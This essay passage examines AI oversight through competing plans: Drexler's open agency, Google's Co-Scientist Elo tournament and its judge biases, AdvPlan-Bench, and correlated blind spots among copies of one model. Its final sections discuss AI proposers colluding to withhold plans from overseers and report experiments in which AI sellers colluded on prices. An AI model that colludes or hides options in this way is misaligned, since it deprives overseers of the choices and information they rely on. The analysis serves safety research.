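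In Drexler's open agency model, an AI that writes a plan doesn't carry it out, so it has less opportunity to use the plan for a purpose of its own. But the model describes roles, and Drexler allows one very capable system to fill several of them. An open agency could therefore have ten proposers that are all copies of the same AI.

One reader of the essay objected that an open agency would be too slow to stop a hostile AI, and perhaps too expensive to compete with ordinary AIs. Another replied that AIs could do the evaluating too, and guessed that the extra checking would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware, which a company might accept where a mistake could bankrupt it. Having AIs evaluate would make the agency faster, but an AI would then make the choice that Drexler's restatement leaves to people.

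The first reader also worried that an agency made of well-behaved parts could still behave badly as a whole, for example by constantly seeking a larger budget. The reply was that people would catch any AI that lied through the logs and stop using it. This doesn't really answer the objection, because budgets can grow without any single AI lying. The reader also asked what the proposal adds beyond giving an organization AI tools, which companies were already doing. Drexler partly concedes this in his essay, where he writes that people often use AI this way and argues that the pattern will scale.

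Another commenter doubted that choosing from a long list conveys much about what people want. Picking one plan out of N conveys log₂ N bits, so even someone who read four billion plans would convey only 32 bits. If the same plans arrived in pairs, with each new pair taking account of the last choice, the person would convey two billion bits. A board that reads 16 plans conveys 4 bits by picking one and 8 bits by judging eight pairs. This is a good argument for revising plans after each comparison. But a choice that conveys little information can still be worth a lot. The board would gain $8 million by choosing the better of the bank deal and the sales plan, and that choice conveys only one bit.

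### How Google's Co-Scientist runs a tournament

Google's Co-Scientist compares proposals in pairs and revises them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a set of AI agents that suggest scientific hypotheses and experiments to test them. Google DeepMind (2026) opened the system to individual researchers in May 2026, when *Nature* published the work.

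A scientist first writes down a research goal, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a certain cancer. The system then repeats these steps:

1. A generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses. It sometimes simulates a debate among experts, or builds a hypothesis from a chain of testable assumptions.
2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for errors and checks whether anyone has already published it.
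3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner each time. Top-ranked ones meet in simulated debates of several turns, and the rest get a single-turn comparison.
4. An evolution agent writes new hypotheses by improving, combining or simplifying the leaders, or by deliberately moving away from them.
5. A meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates, and the system adds its advice to the other agents' prompts.

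A revised hypothesis enters as a new competitor alongside the original and has to win its own matches, so a bad revision can't overwrite a good idea. The scientist can also enter hypotheses, and reads a ranked list and a summary at the end. In the cancer study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours reviewing the results.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and are used to predict the result of a match from the gap between two competitors' ratings. A competitor 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, and one 400 points ahead should win 91% of the time. After each match the winner gains points and the loser loses points, and the change is bigger if the result was a surprise.

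Every hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes another automated research system that also uses Elo, because the judge only has to pick the better of two ideas, not score each one on a consistent scale.

In the Co-Scientist tournament, the ranking agent simulates both sides of each debate and picks the winner. Nobody has to defend a hypothesis to the end, as a debater would under the commitment rule, so a hypothesis may lose because the agent didn't think of a good defense for it.

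### Whether high ratings mean good hypotheses

The best evidence for the ratings comes from GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal and grouped its answers by rating. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. So the ratings track correctness to some extent when a multiple-choice question has one right answer. Choosing between research plans is different, because several plans may be sound while one is much more valuable than the others.

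On 203 open research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones. This is weaker evidence, because the ranking agent assigned the ratings. If it favors a certain style of argument, and the other agents learn from its debates which arguments win, ratings will rise whether or not the science improves.

As an independent check, human experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other AI models on 11 goals, from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5, and with only 11 goals the difference could easily be due to chance. Gottweis and colleagues also call for larger studies.

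The laboratory results are more impressive. Oncologists received 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukemia with existing drugs, and the researchers tested five. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukemia cells in a dish. In a harder version of the task, the system could suggest only drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three of its suggestions, and one, KIRA6, worked in several types of leukemia cell.

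These tests show that the system can find useful candidates, but they give little evidence that its ratings predict which drugs will work, because nobody tested the low-rated ones. If those drugs had worked just as often, the tournament would have added nothing to the oncologists' own selection. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly concludes only that some of the system's candidates received laboratory support in expert-guided settings.

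The AI reviewers were not very good at telling right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, the reflection agent's reviews scored a right answer above a wrong one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a more open task, rediscovering the findings of recent papers, the figure was 52%, and advice from the meta-review agent raised it to 60%. The reviewers scored each answer separately, so debates between paired answers might do better. The Gemini models used were also much weaker than today's.

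Revision seems to help a little. On 134 GPQA questions where a revised answer ranked highest, the best revised answers were right 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the best original answers. The 95% confidence interval for that gain ranges from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11. On the rediscovery task, revision raised average quality from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10, with an interval for the gain of 0.05 to 1.7.

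### Winning because the comparisons are easy

A judge can also favor a hypothesis for reasons unrelated to its quality. When the researchers swapped the order of two hypotheses, the ranking agent with a simple prompt tended to pick whichever came second. Asking the agent to simulate a debate almost eliminated this bias and made it more accurate on pairs of highly rated answers. On ordinary pairs, simulating a debate improved accuracy with the newer of two Gemini models but not the older one.

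Swapping the order in which two plans are presented can't reveal a judge's preference for plans that are easy to compare, because the judge will favor the same plan in either position. Suppose each of the software company's three growth plans is compared with the others equally often. The judge can easily tell that the price rise is better than the sales plan, since both come with revenue forecasts. The bank deal is so different that the judge does only slightly better than guessing when comparing it with either of the others.

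| Plan | True value | Wins against sales plan | Wins against price rise | Wins against bank deal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales plan | $7 million | | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| Price rise | $9 million | 95% | | 45% | 70% |
| Bank deal | $15 million | 55% | 55% | | 55% |

When every pair meets equally often, Elo ratings rank the plans by average win rate. The price rise therefore finishes first, even though the bank deal wins most of the matches between the two, and the company loses $6 million. More matches would only make this result more certain. The price rise ranks first because it reliably beats a weak plan, so a final between the two leaders would be a better way to choose.

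Elo can hide circular preferences in the same way. In the three-way vacation vote, Alaska would get the highest rating because it wins 57.5% of its votes on average, although 60% of the judges prefer Hawaii to Alaska.

Co-Scientist also pairs similar hypotheses more often than different ones. This probably makes each verdict more reliable, but it leaves fewer matches between different kinds of idea. If ten poor plans all started at a rating of 1200 and were matched only against each other, the best of them would rise as high as the best of ten good plans matched the same way. Some matches between different kinds of plan prevent this. The software company would need many of them, because its most important decision is whether to sell through banks at all.

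It is unknown whether Co-Scientist's ratings have this bias. Its judge is instructed to value novelty, which might help an unfamiliar idea. The GPQA results don't show whether the bias exists, since the answers to a multiple-choice question are much more alike than two growth plans. A fairer test would use plans whose value is known and check whether unusual ones get lower ratings than familiar ones of equal value. Until someone runs that test, an overseer should read the top-rated plan of each kind as well as the top-rated plans overall. This would be easy to arrange because Co-Scientist already groups similar hypotheses.

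### AdvPlan-Bench: hostile responses and rival plans

*AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026) tests how plans hold up against an opponent in 150 invented scenarios, such as a humanitarian evacuation or a naval blockade. One side, Blue, has a plan, and the other, Red, responds.

Red responds with hostile actions, which Blue couldn't adopt in place of its own plan. If Blue plans to evacuate people by road, Red might block the road, whereas a rival plan might be to evacuate them by sea. The overseer can learn from a hostile response that a plan is fragile, but not what other plans were available.

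Even as a test of fragility, the main score is limited. It gives each side's plan a quality score q based on its effectiveness, cost and risk, and calculates

Blue's advantage = (q_Blue − q_Red + 2) / 4.

The formula does not account for how the two plans interact. When Red picked the highest-scoring of eight responses instead of using just one, Blue's advantage fell from 0.518 to 0.486. Solving the formula for the score of Blue's plan gives about 0.23 in both cases. The advantage fell only because Red had more responses to choose from, and a response could lower the advantage without exploiting any weakness in Blue's plan.

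The benchmark's only rival plans come from a council of five Blue proposers, one each for movement, information, cyber operations, supplies and protection. Each starts from the same plan and adds an action from its specialty. Red responds to each version, and an adjudicator scores the versions for quality, coherence, difference from the others and resistance to Red's most damaging response. The top two then get an extra action meant to counter that response, such as a second supply route. The adjudicator picks the highest-scoring plan from the originals and the revisions.

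A revised plan was the final choice in 75.3% of scenarios, but the average gain over the best unrevised plan was only 0.012 on the adjudicator's score. The gain could never be negative, because the unrevised plans could still be chosen. The revisions were meant to reduce the pressure from Red, but they reduced it by only 0.003 (confidence interval −0.002 to 0.008), which Kapanova and colleagues call small and uncertain. The revisions may therefore not have made the plans any safer.

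They also report that, on average, 2.17 of Red's eight responses were Pareto-optimal, or undominated, on quality and coherence. These figures again describe hostile responses, but they show what happens as a program samples more candidates. The last row of the table uses the earlier formula for undominated plans with two unrelated scores.

| Responses sampled | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
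| Quality of the best response | 0.163 | 0.221 | 0.265 | 0.288 | 0.313 |
| Diversity of action types | 0 | 0.654 | 0.688 | 0.681 | 0.672 |
| Pareto-optimal responses | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 2.17 | 2.39 |
| Expected with unrelated scores | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.08 | 2.72 | 3.38 |

Random scores would leave 2.72 of eight responses undominated, so 2.17 doesn't indicate an unusually rich set of options. Diversity levels off after about four samples, while quality keeps rising. The program seems to find better versions of the same kinds of response rather than new kinds. However, the average difference between pairs would level off for any generator, because each new sample comes from the same source as the others. The generator was also a script that combined actions at random, not a language model, so these numbers can't show how quickly an AI model would stop producing new kinds of response.

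### Ten proposals from one model

The council's five proposers have an obvious blind spot because they all add to the same starting plan. If that plan moves people by road, none of them will replace the road with ships. Copies of one language model could have a less obvious blind spot, since they learned from the same data and may all overlook the same option.

Suppose a model names the best plan in 20% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten of them all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Now suppose instead that the model never thinks of the best plan on half of all problems, and names it 40% of the time on the rest. It still succeeds in 20% of attempts overall, but the chance that ten attempts all miss is

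0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 50%.

A thousand attempts from the same model would barely improve on this. A second model would help much more if its blind spots were unrelated to the first one's. Five attempts from each model, no more in total than before, would reduce the chance of missing the best plan to (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵)² ≈ 29%. Real models learn from much of the same text, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

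All the agents in Co-Scientist ran on Gemini 2.0, so most of its variety had to come from different prompts, web searches and the scientist's own suggestions. Searching helped the reflection agent recognize ideas that had already been published. Without a search tool, it gave ideas from published papers an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10. With the tool, the score fell to 2.38. But the system relies on open-access papers, so every agent can miss the same paper behind a paywall. It also has access to few negative results.

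Ideas from outside the model may also help. When Co-Scientist developed experts' best guesses on 15 goals, the resulting versions eventually had higher ratings than the hypotheses it developed alone. The ratings again came from the ranking agent, so this result is only suggestive.

An overseer also has to check that instructions to make plans different have some effect. In the first version of AdvPlan-Bench, a setting that was supposed to change how each scenario was framed had no effect, because the program stored it but never used it to write plans.

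### Whether varied proposers would collude

Proposers might also collude to leave out a plan such as the bank deal. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats an argument Drexler first made in an earlier report, that overseers can make such collusion very difficult. Collusion is harder when there are many AIs with different histories and opposed objectives, when their communication is limited, and when each decision is made only once, so that they don't meet repeatedly and see what the others did. It is especially fragile if a single defector can ruin it, as one can here, because any proposer can reveal the bank deal by naming it.

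Critics replied that AIs much smarter than people would cooperate if they all gained from it, whatever the overseer had arranged. The AIs might not even need to communicate if each could predict what the others would do. Some participants thought AIs with different goals would naturally be rivals. Others answered that the AIs could still prefer to work together against people and divide the gains, unless their goals were exact opposites.

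Drexler considers this too vague to rule out a promising approach. He argues that the critics claim collusion is inevitable in every arrangement, while he needs only one arrangement that prevents it. His logic is fair, but an overseer needs to know which arrangement works and how to build it. Drexler also accepts that copies of a model will give the same deceptive answer to the same question, so an overseer should sometimes count them as a single source.

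Another commenter found Drexler's case convincing for large, carefully designed groups, but thought two very capable AIs would almost certainly collude in an unrestricted game such as debate. If so, pairing a proposer with a single challenger is a poor safeguard against the most capable systems, even with zero-sum scoring.

The closest experiments are about pricing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI sellers set prices repeatedly and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level.

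| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient AIs | 22% |
| One patient AI and one that wants quick profits | 10% |
| Two AIs, one with less market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller AI model | 21% |
| Three patient AIs | 36% |
| Four patient AIs | 11% |
| Five patient AIs | 3% |

Different objectives and different information weakened collusion, as Drexler would expect. Adding sellers also weakened it, but only from the fourth seller onwards. Using models of different sizes made almost no difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

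Using models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers, using cheap models from four companies. When all four sellers were Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly. The figure was 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and zero for GPT. On average, mixed markets were no less collusive than uniform ones. The only mix that was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market had one seller from each company.

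The pricing experiments are only a rough guide to how proposers would behave in a planning tournament. The sellers met repeatedly and could usually see each other's prices, two conditions that Drexler lists as helping collusion. They could also all profit from high prices at once. In a tournament that rewards only the best plan, a proposer that hides the bank deal gives up a likely win, so it would need some other reason to stay silent. Still, the experiments suggest that an overseer who wants varied proposers should give them different information and objectives, and not rely on different brands alone.
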